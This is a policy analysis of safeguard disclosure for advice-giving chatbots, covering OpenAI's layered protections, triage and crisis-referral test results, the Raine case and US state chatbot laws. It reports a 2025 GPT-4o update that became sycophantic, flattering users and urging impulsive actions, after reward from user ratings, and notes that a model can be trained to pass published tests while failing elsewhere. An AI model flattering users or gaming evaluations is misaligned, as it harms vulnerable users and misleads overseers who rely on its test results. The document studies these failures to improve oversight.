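# What Deployers of Advice-Giving AI Should Be Required to Disclose About Safeguards

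## Advice-giving AI and its safeguards

Advice-giving AI is any AI product that answers people's questions about what to do in matters such as health, money, law or a personal crisis. It includes general chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and narrower apps, such as symptom checkers and coaching apps, that smaller companies build on another company's model. Safeguards are the measures that the companies offering these products take to prevent or limit harmful advice. A disclosure rule requires companies to publish facts about their safeguards.

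The clearest figures on how many people take such advice are for health. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults in June 2026, found that 34% use chatbots for at least one of eight health purposes. A quarter use them to work out what is causing a symptom, and 15% to decide whether to see a doctor. KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), a March poll, found that 32% had used them for health information over the previous year. HealthDay's *One in Four Use AI for Health Information* (2026) reports Gallup's figure of one in four from late 2025. The three surveys asked different questions, so wording may explain part of the rise between late 2025 and June 2026. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) gives the company's own count of more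 than 300 million people a week who bring health questions to ChatGPT.

Figures for emotional crises are scarcer. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of the company's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI cautions that such conversations are hard to detect and that the estimate could change significantly.

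### One message and the layers behind it

Suppose a man tells ChatGPT that he has been thinking about ending his life, and then asks a question about his sleeping pills. In posts published between August 2025 and May 2026, OpenAI described many of the safeguards meant to prevent a harmful reply.

Training provides most of the protection. The developer adjusts the model itself so that it tends to answer some requests in one way and not another. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) explains that since early 2023 the company has trained its models to withhold self-harm instructions and to shift into supportive language. With GPT-5, OpenAI added a method called safe completions, which teaches the model to give as much help as it safely can, perhaps a partial or general answer, where an older model might have refused. Training changes how likely an answer is but rules nothing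 out, so the man will probably, but not certainly, get sympathy and no dosage.

The software sends the model the man's message along with standing instructions that he never sees. The company running the product writes these instructions, which cover things like tone and forbidden topics.

OpenAI also filters the model's replies with classifiers, which are programs that sort text into categories. It blocks replies that breach the model's safety training, with stricter protection for minors and for people who have not logged in. Other automated systems check users' messages for signs of danger. OpenAI conceded that some content had got through, usually because a classifier had underrated its seriousness.

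The product can also hand the conversation to a different model. In September 2025, OpenAI said it was beginning to send conversations with signs of acute distress to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) quotes the company as saying that its reasoning model applies safety guidelines more consistently.

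ChatGPT also refers people in crisis to the 988 hotline in the United States, Samaritans in Britain, and an international directory of helplines elsewhere. As OpenAI described it in August 2025, this referral was part of the model's trained behaviour and not a separate mechanism. OpenAI acknowledged that parts of the safety training can degrade in long conversations, so a model that gave the hotline number at the start might, many messages later, give an answer it should have withheld. Refusal and referral both depend on the same training, so they can weaken together even if they are listed as separate safeguards.

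The man might have mentioned suicide last week but ask only about the pills tonight. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes the safety summaries it introduced for such cases. A specially trained model writes short factual notes about earlier warning signs. ChatGPT keeps these notes for a limited time and uses them only when there is a serious safety concern.

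ChatGPT's safeguards depend partly on the user's age. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes a model that estimates whether an account holder is under 18 from the account's age, hours of activity and patterns of use, and the age the person gave. When the estimate is uncertain, ChatGPT applies stricter settings, which reduce exposure to depictions of self-harm, among other things. An adult wrongly placed under these settings can have them removed by sending a selfie to an identity-checking service.

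Automated safeguards may lead to human review. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature, available since May 2026, that lets adults name a friend or relative as a "trusted contact". If the automated systems detect a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may alert the contact, and a small trained team aims to review the case in under an hour. If the reviewers agree, the contact gets a brief notice that leaves out the conversation. None of this happens unless the user has already named a contact in their settings. By contrast, as OpenAI described it in 2025, human review of threats to other people required no opt-in, and reviewers could ban the account or refer an imminent threat to the police.

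Far fewer of these layers would apply if the man had described chest pain. Trusted Contact covers self-harm, and safety summaries cover self-harm and harm to others. For medical emergencies, OpenAI emphasises training. It reports that its free model has become better at recognising when someone may need urgent care, and that it scores models against physicians' criteria, which include whether they escalate appropriately. A company can therefore describe its safeguards truthfully and at length, and a reader may still wrongly assume that each one covers every kind of advice.

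### Who controls which layer

A developer trains the underlying model. A deployer offers the product to the public, whether or not it built the model (some statutes use the term "operator", and the EU's AI Act defines "deployer" more narrowly). OpenAI is both the developer and the deployer of ChatGPT. When another company rents OpenAI's model through an API, a paid connection that lets the company's software send text to the model and receive text back, OpenAI is just the developer. OpenAI calls these customers "developers" in its own documents, but they are deployers as defined here.

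A hypothetical six-person firm sells a sleep-coaching app built on an OpenAI model. The table shows who controls what in each product.

| Layer | ChatGPT | The sleep-coaching app |
|---|---|---|
| Training, including trained crisis referral | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Fixed rules that no customer can override | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Standing instructions for the product | OpenAI | The firm |
| Filters | OpenAI | The firm, on top of any that OpenAI runs |
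| Choice of model, and routing between models | OpenAI | The firm, among the models it rents |
| Age check | OpenAI | The firm |
| Human review of a user in crisis | OpenAI | The firm, if it has anyone to do it |

The division follows from OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave and ranks instructions by authority. Only OpenAI can set the top two levels. "Root" rules apply everywhere, while "system" rules can vary by product or by the user's age. Below those come the API customer's instructions, then the user's, then defaults that context alone can override. OpenAI updated this ranking when it revised the document in October 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reported that the basic arrangement still held, with OpenAI setting the boundaries and training the models, and its customers directing their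 applications within those boundaries.

The small firm inherits narrower safeguards than it may suppose. In the 2025 version, the root rules are mostly prohibitions, such as the one on causing direct physical harm. OpenAI also commits to giving ChatGPT users easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information. It encourages API customers to do the same but, subject to its usage policies, does not require it. Suppose the firm has told the model to discuss only sleep, to avoid paying for unrelated chat, and a user writes the same message about ending his life. The model should still refuse to help him do it. But the firm can learn only by testing its own app whether the model will also set aside the firm's instruction and offer a crisis line.

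Neither company sees the whole arrangement. OpenAI notes that API customers may not know that it has inserted system messages, or what those messages contain. The model, meanwhile, cannot detect whether it is interacting with a member of the public or only with the customer's software. A rule that puts the whole duty on the deployer would require the six-person firm to describe training it did not do and instructions it may not be able to read. A duty on the developer alone would not cover the instruction about sleep.

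### Five documents that carry this kind of information

Two of the documents come from the AI industry. One is the model card, which describes a single model. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the format in 2018. *AI System Disclosures* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, lists the usual contents as intended uses, predictable misuses, performance across different groups and conditions, data, and caveats. The developer writes the card, normally at release, for readers who are mostly engineers. The amount of information varies greatly between companies.

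A system card covers the whole system that people use, including safeguards outside the model. The company that makes the system also writes the card, usually for a launch, though some of OpenAI's cards include tests by outside evaluators. The contents vary by company. In *Blueprints of Trust*, Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025) counted 22 system cards from Meta. These explain to ordinary readers how Facebook and Instagram rank posts, while cards from OpenAI and the AI developer Anthropic report safety tests on new models. Microsoft publishes much the same material as "Transparency Notes".

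The other three come from medicine. A drug label is the official prescribing information for a medicine. The manufacturer drafts it, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves the wording along with the drug, and the manufacturer revises it as new harms are discovered. Doctors and pharmacists are the main readers.

A trial registry is a public database of studies. The sponsor or lead investigator enters the plan before or soon after the study starts and adds the results later. Staff at ClinicalTrials.gov, the American registry, check entries for completeness and obvious errors but don't vouch for the science. The most important readers are researchers, who can compare what a team published with what it had said it would measure.

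A device summary sets out the evidence for a medical device. When the FDA approves a high-risk device, such as an artificial heart valve, it publishes a Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data. When the FDA clears a device as similar to an earlier one, the manufacturer writes a shorter 510(k) summary, which the FDA then posts. Clinicians, hospital buyers and rival manufacturers read both kinds of summary.

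The FDA can keep a drug off the market until its maker changes the label's wording, but no US regulator can hold back an AI model until its developer changes the system card.

### How disclosure can reduce harm

Disclosure protects people only when someone acts on it. *Full Disclosure* (2007), by Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil, explains how this happens under targeted transparency, in which a government requires organisations to publish standardised, comparable facts about particular products or practices for a stated public purpose. The book describes a cycle in which a company publishes the facts, people notice and understand them, they change what they buy or do, and the company sees the change and improves its product. If any step fails, the cycle stops. The information therefore has to reach people when and where they already make the decision, as a hygiene grade in a restaurant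 window does, and managers have to see the reaction in something they already watch, such as sales.

The cycle is least likely to start with users of advice-giving AI, though it could. The man with the sleeping pills will not stop to read a document. But he, or a parent choosing an app for a teenager, might read three lines when installing it if every app gave the same three, covering points such as whether the app checks age and whether a person ever looks at a crisis. Few users feel a need to look for more. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 95% of people who use chatbots for health find the information at least somewhat helpful, but advice can seem helpful and still be wrong. Some users also have few alternatives. In the survey that HealthDay reported, 14% of those who had used AI for health information in the past month said they could not pay for a doctor's visit.

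Experts, journalists and institutional buyers can read detailed disclosures on users' behalf. A hospital deciding whether to license a chatbot has the time and staff to do so, and the seller loses money if the hospital declines. These readers need the test conversations or a fair description of them, the number of cases, the definition of a failure, and the failure rate before and after a change, all of which would be useless on an installation screen. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that safe responses had "improved by 50%" in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm, but it did not give the starting rate. If the figure is a relative gain, it could mean a rise from 40% to 60%, which leaves a failure rate of 40% on those tests, or a rise from 60% to 90%, which leaves a failure rate of 10%.

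The company may also improve because it knows that others will look at its figures. Someone inside has to measure a failure before anyone can publish the figure, and a bad figure is awkward for a manager even if no customer ever reads it. NTIA described a related effect when it wrote that standardised documents could prompt reflection among the companies that write them. The company must publish the figure repeatedly and define it the same way each time, or nobody can tell whether it has improved. OpenAI's 2025 figures on distressed users came with a warning that "future measurements may not be directly comparable to past ones". There may be good scientific reasons for that, such as a better definition of failure, but a company that can change the definition every year is under much less pressure to improve. A fixed definition also has a drawback, because the company can train its model to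 do well on the published test while the model keeps failing in conversations unlike the test.

NTIA's approach to serving different readers was to publish at several levels of detail, with a short standard label for the public, fuller technical material for specialists, and some information for government alone. That settles the format, but the drafter of a rule still has to decide which reader's action is supposed to prevent which harm, because a label that helps a parent compare two apps shares almost no content with a table that lets a hospital check a failure rate.

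## Which failures a disclosure must reveal

A drafter can check a proposed disclosure against a well-documented past failure. This means finding out what the company had published before the failure, identifying the missing item that would have revealed the risk, and naming someone who could have read that item and acted on it in time. The last step is the hardest, because after any accident it is much easier to think of facts that would have been interesting to know than of a person who would have done something different.

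Four failures between 2024 and 2026 are documented well enough to show what a disclosure must reveal. All four involve OpenAI's models, partly because so many people use ChatGPT and partly because OpenAI published its own account of two of them.

### Exam scores and real users

OpenAI added GPT-4o to ChatGPT in May 2024 and made GPT-5 the default model in August 2025. The health section of OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (8 August 2024) lists 22 evaluations drawn from 11 sets of questions. On MedQA, a popular set that tests the knowledge required for the US medical licensing exam, GPT-4o answered 89.4% of questions correctly, compared with 78.2% for the previous model.

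*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, February 2026) reports a randomised trial of the same model. The trial began thirteen days after the card's date. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers assigned 1,298 British adults to one of four groups. Three groups used a chatbot, running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly an internet search or their own knowledge.

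Working alone from a full scenario, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as the people using the models, and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

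Information got lost in both directions between users and models. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of what the model needed. Users also missed good suggestions. GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition in about 66% of conversations, far more often than users included one in their final answers. On average, the models suggested 2.2 possible conditions per conversation, of which about a third were right, and left the user to choose. When two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar messages, the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

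OpenAI warned beneath the scores in its system card that the evaluations "do not measure their utility in real-world workflows". That is true, but it gives neither the direction nor the size of the gap between exam scores and usefulness in practice. A reasonable person might have guessed that a model with 89% on the exam would help ordinary people at least a little. Bean and colleagues tested models on 236 MedQA questions about the conditions in their scenarios and found that the models' scores were largely uncorrelated with their users' results. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20% on the matching scenario.

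The missing item is a test result for people using the product, printed beside the model's own score. OpenAI's product managers could have used this result, and so could a health service deciding whether to sign a contract for a chatbot as patients' first point of contact. Such a test is also practical. Participants cost about £2,900 in total, at £2.25 each, and data collection took less than eight weeks, although the doctors' and researchers' time would cost extra.

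The participants acted out a scenario without the fear of real symptoms, and the three models are now old. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but were unsure whether users would do better. The trial is therefore weak evidence about today's ChatGPT, but much better evidence that a model's score alone does not predict how well its users will do.

### The triage test of ChatGPT Health

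OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a part of ChatGPT for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Two days later, researchers at Mount Sinai in New York began testing its triage, meaning its advice on how urgently someone needs care. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues published the results on 23 February in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026).

The team wrote 30 scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as laboratory results. They entered each of the 60 cases 16 times, varying the patient's race and sex, obstacles such as lack of insurance, and whether a friend or relative had played down the symptoms. Three physicians had set the right level of urgency, from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency department now).

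ChatGPT Health was most accurate in the middle of the urgency scale. Among cases with a single correct answer, it was right 93% of the time when the patient could wait weeks, but only 48% of the time in emergencies. In the other 52% of emergency runs (33 of 64), it advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

The 52% should be read with caution because it comes from 64 runs covering just two conditions, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. When the team added stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, ChatGPT Health got all 128 runs right. One peer reviewer objected that the 960 runs did not amount to 960 separate tests, because changing details like the patient's race had little effect on the answers.

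The prompts were also unlike anything a patient would write, because each one demanded a single letter and ruled out clarifying questions. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, reran the 60 cases on six other models, since ChatGPT Health was not available in Australia. On the four emergency cases, the models gave too little urgency in 17% of runs with the original prompt and in 50% when they could answer freely. The free answers with too little urgency all still recommended care the same day, which counted as C on the four-letter scale. In an earlier experiment with the researchers' own asthma case, three of five models scored between 0% and 24% when they had to pick a letter, but recommended emergency care every time when they could write a normal reply.

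OpenAI made a similar defence in a news story that Word & Brown republished. A spokesperson said that people should ask the chatbot follow-up questions and add context, not rely on one reply to one message. If so, the company should publish results for such conversations.

The 52% is therefore not a reliable estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies. But the study does show that its performance differed greatly from one emergency to another, and the replication found that a test's format can change the result as much as the choice of model.

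The relevant published test was HealthBench, OpenAI's own health benchmark. It scores models' replies against criteria written by physicians, and emergency referral is one of its core themes. OpenAI had therefore tested for the right kind of failure, but an average can conceal it. In the Mount Sinai test, ChatGPT Health's accuracy across all the cases with one correct answer was 66%, and that figure would be the same whether the errors were on sore throats or asthma attacks. The missing figure is the failure rate for emergencies alone, broken down by condition, with a description of the test format. With that information, an asthma charity could tell its members not to accept reassurance from a chatbot when their inhaler has stopped working.

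The team's findings on crisis referral are harder to dismiss. ChatGPT Health can show a "Help is available" banner that links to the 988 hotline. The researchers tested it with seven scenarios involving suicidal thoughts, each in two versions and 16 variants. According to the study's supplementary tables, the banner appeared in only 41 of 224 runs. For a 27-year-old patient who had thought about an overdose, it appeared in all 16 runs when his message contained only his symptoms and history, but in none of the 16 when it also contained normal laboratory results. The strange prompt cannot explain that difference, because both versions demanded the same kind of answer. The banner's appearance also did not correspond to the level of danger. In three scenarios, the patient had active suicidal thoughts and a method in mind, yet only one of the six versions ever triggered the banner. It appeared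 in 23 of 32 runs for a patient who had no method in mind.

The problem was not visible in the written replies. In all 32 runs for the 27-year-old, ChatGPT Health recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, an answer the physicians had accepted. A benchmark that grades only replies, as HealthBench does, would have passed all 32 on urgency, whether or not the banner appeared. OpenAI had said publicly that ChatGPT refers people in crisis to 988, but describing a safeguard does not show how reliably it works. A suicide-prevention organisation would have needed the share of test conversations in which the banner appeared, along with a few of the messages. Seven scenarios were enough to expose the pattern, so a company's test would not have to be large.

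Newer models still make both kinds of error. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a study of questions about breathing problems, ChatGPT-5.5 understated the urgency in 4 of 50 high-risk answers, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11. *Large language models for late-life depression* tested how fully chatbots respond to a crisis. ChatGPT gave a complete response in 12 of 30 cases, Gemini in 8 and the Chinese chatbot Doubao in 4. An incomplete response may still contain the most important advice, so the other responses were not necessarily outright failures.

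### The sycophantic update of April 2025

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to please users at the expense of accuracy or of their interests. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o over Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April 2025, and by Sunday it could see that something was wrong. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, describes a model that validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday and started restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

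The sycophancy came from training. OpenAI rewards a model for answers that score well on several signals, and this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it, and the automated tests generally looked good. A small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it, probably in part because people tend to like flattery. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's public Model Spec discouraged it and staff had been discussing the risk for a while. OpenAI gave the favorable results more weight than its testers' unease and released the update,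 a decision it later called "the wrong call".

An outsider looking for documentation that weekend would have found very little. OpenAI described its safety testing in system cards only for big launches. The GPT-4o card was more than eight months old, and OpenAI had by its own count made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since launch. It had not announced this update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, and it later admitted that the release notes contained too little information.

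The 2024 card discusses emotional reliance, which is related to sycophancy. OpenAI wrote that some early testers had used language suggesting a bond with the model, and promised to study such reliance further. But the card's main text reports no test for sycophancy and does not list it as untested.

A better notice in April probably wouldn't have helped much, because OpenAI was already reversing the update by the time most people could have read it. A list of untested risks in the August 2024 card would have been more useful. It would have given outside researchers eight months to build a sycophancy test themselves. The OpenAI managers who approved the update, who were the readers most likely to have changed the outcome, would also have known that the company had told the public that nobody had measured sycophancy.

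OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a launch and to publish known limitations with smaller updates. In October 2025, it added emotional reliance, and mental health emergencies other than suicide, to the standard tests for new models. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about emotional reliance, it scored the newest version of GPT-5 at 97% and the previous version at 50%. OpenAI had chosen these conversations to provoke failures, so 50% was not the rate in ordinary use. On 26 August, OpenAI had said only that GPT-5 showed "meaningful improvements" in areas including emotional reliance. That could be true of a model that scored 50%, but a parent or a journalist would have learned far more from the score.

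### Long conversations and the Raine case

Adam's Law is named after Adam Raine, a Californian high-school student who died by suicide on 11 April 2025, at 16, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI on 26 August, the same day the company published its statement that parts of the model's safety training can degrade in long conversations.

The two sides disagree about what the conversations show. Fortune (2025) reported that Raine had mentioned suicide 213 times and the chatbot 1,275 times, and that the chatbot sometimes offered crisis resources but often did not. OpenAI told the court that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and did not cause his death, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI also said he had described having suicidal thoughts starting several years before he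 used the product. These counts are compatible, because a chatbot can refer someone to help a hundred times and fail on other occasions. The number of referrals therefore means little without the number of times a referral was due.

Beforehand, OpenAI had reported in the 2024 system card that GPT-4o's text answers were safe 95% of the time in its tests on prohibited content. It had also hired outside testers, who held multi-turn conversations and covered many topics, including self-harm. But the main results do not separate short conversations from long ones.

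According to PPC Land, a trade news site, the family's complaint cites the system card for GPT-5, dated 7 August 2025, as evidence about the older GPT-4o. GPT-4o had reportedly scored 100% on self-harm in tests with a single prompt but 73.5% in dialogues of several turns. Tech Policy Press reported the family's argument that this "critical defect" became apparent only when the card came out. If the complaint has the figures right, GPT-4o failed more than a quarter of the time on the more realistic multi-turn test, and the public could not see that until the model had been in ChatGPT for about 15 months.

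The missing item is a failure rate for each conversation length, measured in messages. A boy in crisis would not have read it, and his parents probably would not have either. But a paediatricians' association or a school district might have, and could have used it to advise families to worry less about a single question and more about a teenager who talks to a chatbot for hours. No one can know whether that advice would have reached the Raines.

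OpenAI had told the public that it used classifiers, but not what happened when they flagged one message after another from the same person, which would have been more useful to know. Fortune reported that OpenAI's systems had identified 377 of the messages as self-harm content, and the *First Amended Complaint* alleges that those systems tracked the boy's decline and never stopped it. They may also have missed the risk when it was greatest, since OpenAI's classifier scored the last photograph he uploaded at 0% for self-harm risk, according to Tech Policy Press's account of the complaint. In its August statement, OpenAI said that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. That choice is defensible, but a school or a parent should be able to learn of it before relying on the product.

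OpenAI has since changed a good deal. A week after the August statement, *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* promised parental controls within a month. In October, OpenAI estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable on a new set of long, difficult conversations. On a separate set of more than 1,000 hard conversations about suicide and self-harm, the new GPT-5 scored 91% and its predecessor 77%. These rates depend partly on who is judging, since the clinicians OpenAI asked to rate answers about mental health agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

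### Five recurring gaps

| Gap | Failure that exposed it | What a company could disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Tests cover the model and not people using it | Users in the randomised trial did far worse than the models | Results from real users, beside the model's own score |
| Test conversations are short | The Raine case | Failure rate by number of messages |
| Untested risks go unmentioned | The sycophantic update | A list of foreseeable risks, each marked "tested" or "not tested" |
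| The product changes after the card comes out | The sycophantic update | A dated notice of each change, with the tests repeated for it |
| Safeguards outside the model have no results | The crisis banner in ChatGPT Health, and the flagged messages in the Raine case | How often each safeguard activates when it should, and what happens next |

Companies could appear to close some of these gaps without actually closing them. For example, a company could meet a requirement for user testing by having a second model play the patient, so the rule should say that the users must be human. Bean and colleagues tried using simulated patients in place of paid volunteers. The simulated patients chose the right action 57% of the time, against about 43% for the people in the trial. They also varied much less than people do. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients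 got the action right or all ten got it wrong. OpenAI has since described new tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health. Such tests may be good at finding failures, but the trial gives no reason to trust them as estimates of how often real people will encounter one.

Outside researchers can't be relied on to supply the missing evidence about long conversations, because they also mostly test short ones. Long conversations are slow and expensive for an academic team to stage, whereas the company already has real ones on its servers. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) gave each chatbot everything it needed in one message. Even so, the chatbots rated 23 emergencies as less urgent than they were, and reported high confidence each time. A user could not have spotted those errors from the chatbot's tone.

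A list of untested risks could grow into pages of boilerplate, especially if the company writes it. The GPT-4o card's promise to study emotional reliance shows how a risk can appear in a document without the reader learning whether anyone has measured it. It would be better if someone else wrote the list and the company had to give one of two answers for each item.

The company should not decide which post-release changes are important enough to announce. OpenAI thought its April 2025 update was subtle, but later concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch".

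### Hindsight, and how to avoid it

Anyone who applies this method already knows which risk turned out to matter. Now that the triage study is out, a failure rate for asthma seems an obvious thing to publish, but in December 2025 asthma was one of hundreds of conditions a company might have singled out. The method also ignores the burden that the rest of a disclosure puts on readers. The GPT-4o card has long passages on voice imitation, hacking contests and biological threats, which would not have warned anyone about these four failures. They may still have been worth writing. But if each new failure adds an item and none is ever removed, the document will soon be too long for the people who are supposed to act on it.

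The cases are also a biased sample. They came to light through a lawsuit, a public embarrassment and two academic studies, and all of them concern health or emotional distress. Someone who loses money because a chatbot misread a tenancy agreement may never find out why, and a medical journal is unlikely to report it. Gaps specific to legal and financial advice could be just as serious and would not appear in the table.

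One partial remedy is to check whether a company's disclosure after one failure would have helped readers anticipate the next. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its classifiers sometimes underestimated the severity of content. That statement identified a type of failure but not when it would occur. A careful reader could have inferred that a new crisis banner would probably miss some people, as it did in the triage study, but not that normal blood test results would stop the banner from appearing.

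A forward-looking test would have two similar groups of outsiders forecast how often the product will fail in a set of specified situations, before anyone has run them. One group would read the disclosure and the other only the company's marketing. Testers would then run the situations with real users and score the forecasts. If a group forecasts a failure rate of *p* in each situation and the observed rate is *f*, its error is the average of (*p* − *f*)² over all the situations. The disclosure is informative if its readers have the lower error. Suppose that in one situation the marketing group forecasts 5%, the disclosure group forecasts 20%, and the product fails 25% of the time. The squared errors are 0.04 for the marketing group and 0.0025 for the disclosure group.

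The closest example so far is Bean and colleagues' comparison of simulated and human users. They fitted a line through the scenario-by-scenario results. A slope of 1 would mean that a ten-point rise in the simulated score went with a ten-point rise in the human score. The slopes for choosing the right action were between 0.20 and 0.33. The slopes for naming a relevant condition were between −0.17 and −0.01, which amounts to no relationship. A regulator could ask for a comparison like this before making any test score a compulsory disclosure, and on this evidence neither the simulated scores nor the exam scores would qualify.

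Readers can make predictions only about situations that somebody has thought to specify. For example, in April 2025 OpenAI had dozens of ways to measure its new model, but its release tests did not cover sycophancy.

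## What the law already requires

As of December 2026, American states and the European Union require companies to disclose a lot about advice-giving AI, but none of the laws in the table below requires a deployer to tell the public how often its safeguards fail.

A company may have to tell users that they are talking to an AI, publish a protocol (an account of what it does when, say, a user mentions suicide), report numbers, or submit to outside checks. Some of these duties have not yet taken effect, and a court or Congress could block the state laws before they do.

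| Law | Kind of duty | What the company must do | Who sees it | From |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | Notice | Say that the chatbot is an AI, if a reasonable person could be misled | Users | 1 January 2026 |
| California SB 243 | Protocol | Publish details of its suicide and self-harm protocol | Anyone | 1 January 2026 |
| California SB 243 | Numbers | Report each year how many crisis referrals it issued, along with its protocols | The state, which posts the data | 1 July 2027 |
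| Adam's Law (California SB 1119) | Protocol | Publish a child safety policy | Anyone | 1 July 2027 |
| Adam's Law | Outside check | Assess risks to children before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot | The company and its auditor | 1 July 2027 |
| Adam's Law | Outside check | Undergo an independent audit every two years | Summaries go to the Attorney General and the public | First audit by 1 January 2029 |
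| Utah HB 452 | Notice | Say that a mental-health chatbot is an AI | Users | May 2025 |
| Utah HB 452 | Protocol (optional) | File a safeguard policy in return for a legal defence | The state | May 2025 |
| EU AI Act | Notice | Design the product so that people know it is an AI | Users | 2 August 2026 |
| EU AI Act | Numbers | Give accuracy figures and known risks for a "high-risk" system | Organisations using the system | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

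The California rows follow the enacted texts of *SB 243* (CalMatters, 2025) and Adam's Law (CalMatters, 2026), both reproduced by the news organisation CalMatters. CalMatters updated its Adam's Law page after Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 10 September. Earlier versions of both bills would have made more information public.

### Which chatbots the state laws cover

SB 243 applies to "companion chatbots", which it defines as any AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses, is capable of meeting a user's social needs, and can sustain a relationship across several interactions. Adam's Law uses the same definition. The lawyers Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, conclude that the definition probably covers some general-purpose chatbots, because it depends on what a system can do, not on what its maker designed it for.

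Eleven other states have passed similar laws. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Chatbot Laws*, sort the twelve into three groups by how they define the chatbots they cover. The broadest laws cover nearly any public chatbot that simulates human conversation. The middle group, which includes California's, covers chatbots able to sustain a relationship. The narrowest laws cover only chatbots that are designed to simulate a relationship and that ask unprompted questions about the user's emotions.

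| State | Definition | Deployer publishes protocol | Deployer publishes referral count | Deployer reports count to state | In force from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Middle | Yes | No | Yes, from July 2027 | 1 January 2026 |
| Colorado | Broad | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1 January 2027 |
| Connecticut | Middle | Yes | No | No | 1 January 2027 |
| Georgia | Narrow | Yes | Yes | No | 1 July 2027 |
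| Hawaii | Narrow | No | No | Yes, from January 2028 | 14 July 2026 |
| Idaho | Broad | No | No | No | 1 July 2027 |
| Iowa | Broad | No | No | No | 1 July 2027 |
| Nebraska | Broad | No | No | No | 1 July 2027 |
| New York | Narrow | No | No | No | 5 November 2025 |
| Oregon | Narrow | Yes | Yes | No | 1 January 2027 |
| Rhode Island | Narrow | No | No | Yes | 1 January 2027 |
| Washington | Middle | Yes | Yes | No | 1 January 2027 |

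Lawyers disagree on how to classify some states' laws. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) puts Connecticut in the broad group.

All twelve laws require some form of notice that the chatbot is an AI and a protocol for referring users in crisis to help. Most add duties for users under 18, such as blocking sexual content. All twelve also place the duties on whoever offers the chatbot to the public, whatever model it runs on. Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska expressly protect the model's developer from liability for another company's product.

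California's definition may well cover the hypothetical six-person firm's sleep-coaching app if the app remembers users and chats with them about their lives. In Oregon, the answer might depend on whether the app opens each morning by asking how the user feels. If either law applies, the firm is in the awkward position of having to publish a protocol for safeguards that are mostly inside OpenAI's model. *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026), by the law firm Orrick, notes that companies that license a chatbot may have limited visibility into it and control over it.

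Companies and campaigners fought over these definitions in the spring of 2026. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook*, a news report from March, compared bills in Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska. All six resembled a bill Oregon had just passed, and all but Georgia's added an exception for chatbots inside another service. Critics feared this would exempt companies such as Google and Meta. The bills also restricted lawsuits by individuals and limited when a company had to treat a user as a child.

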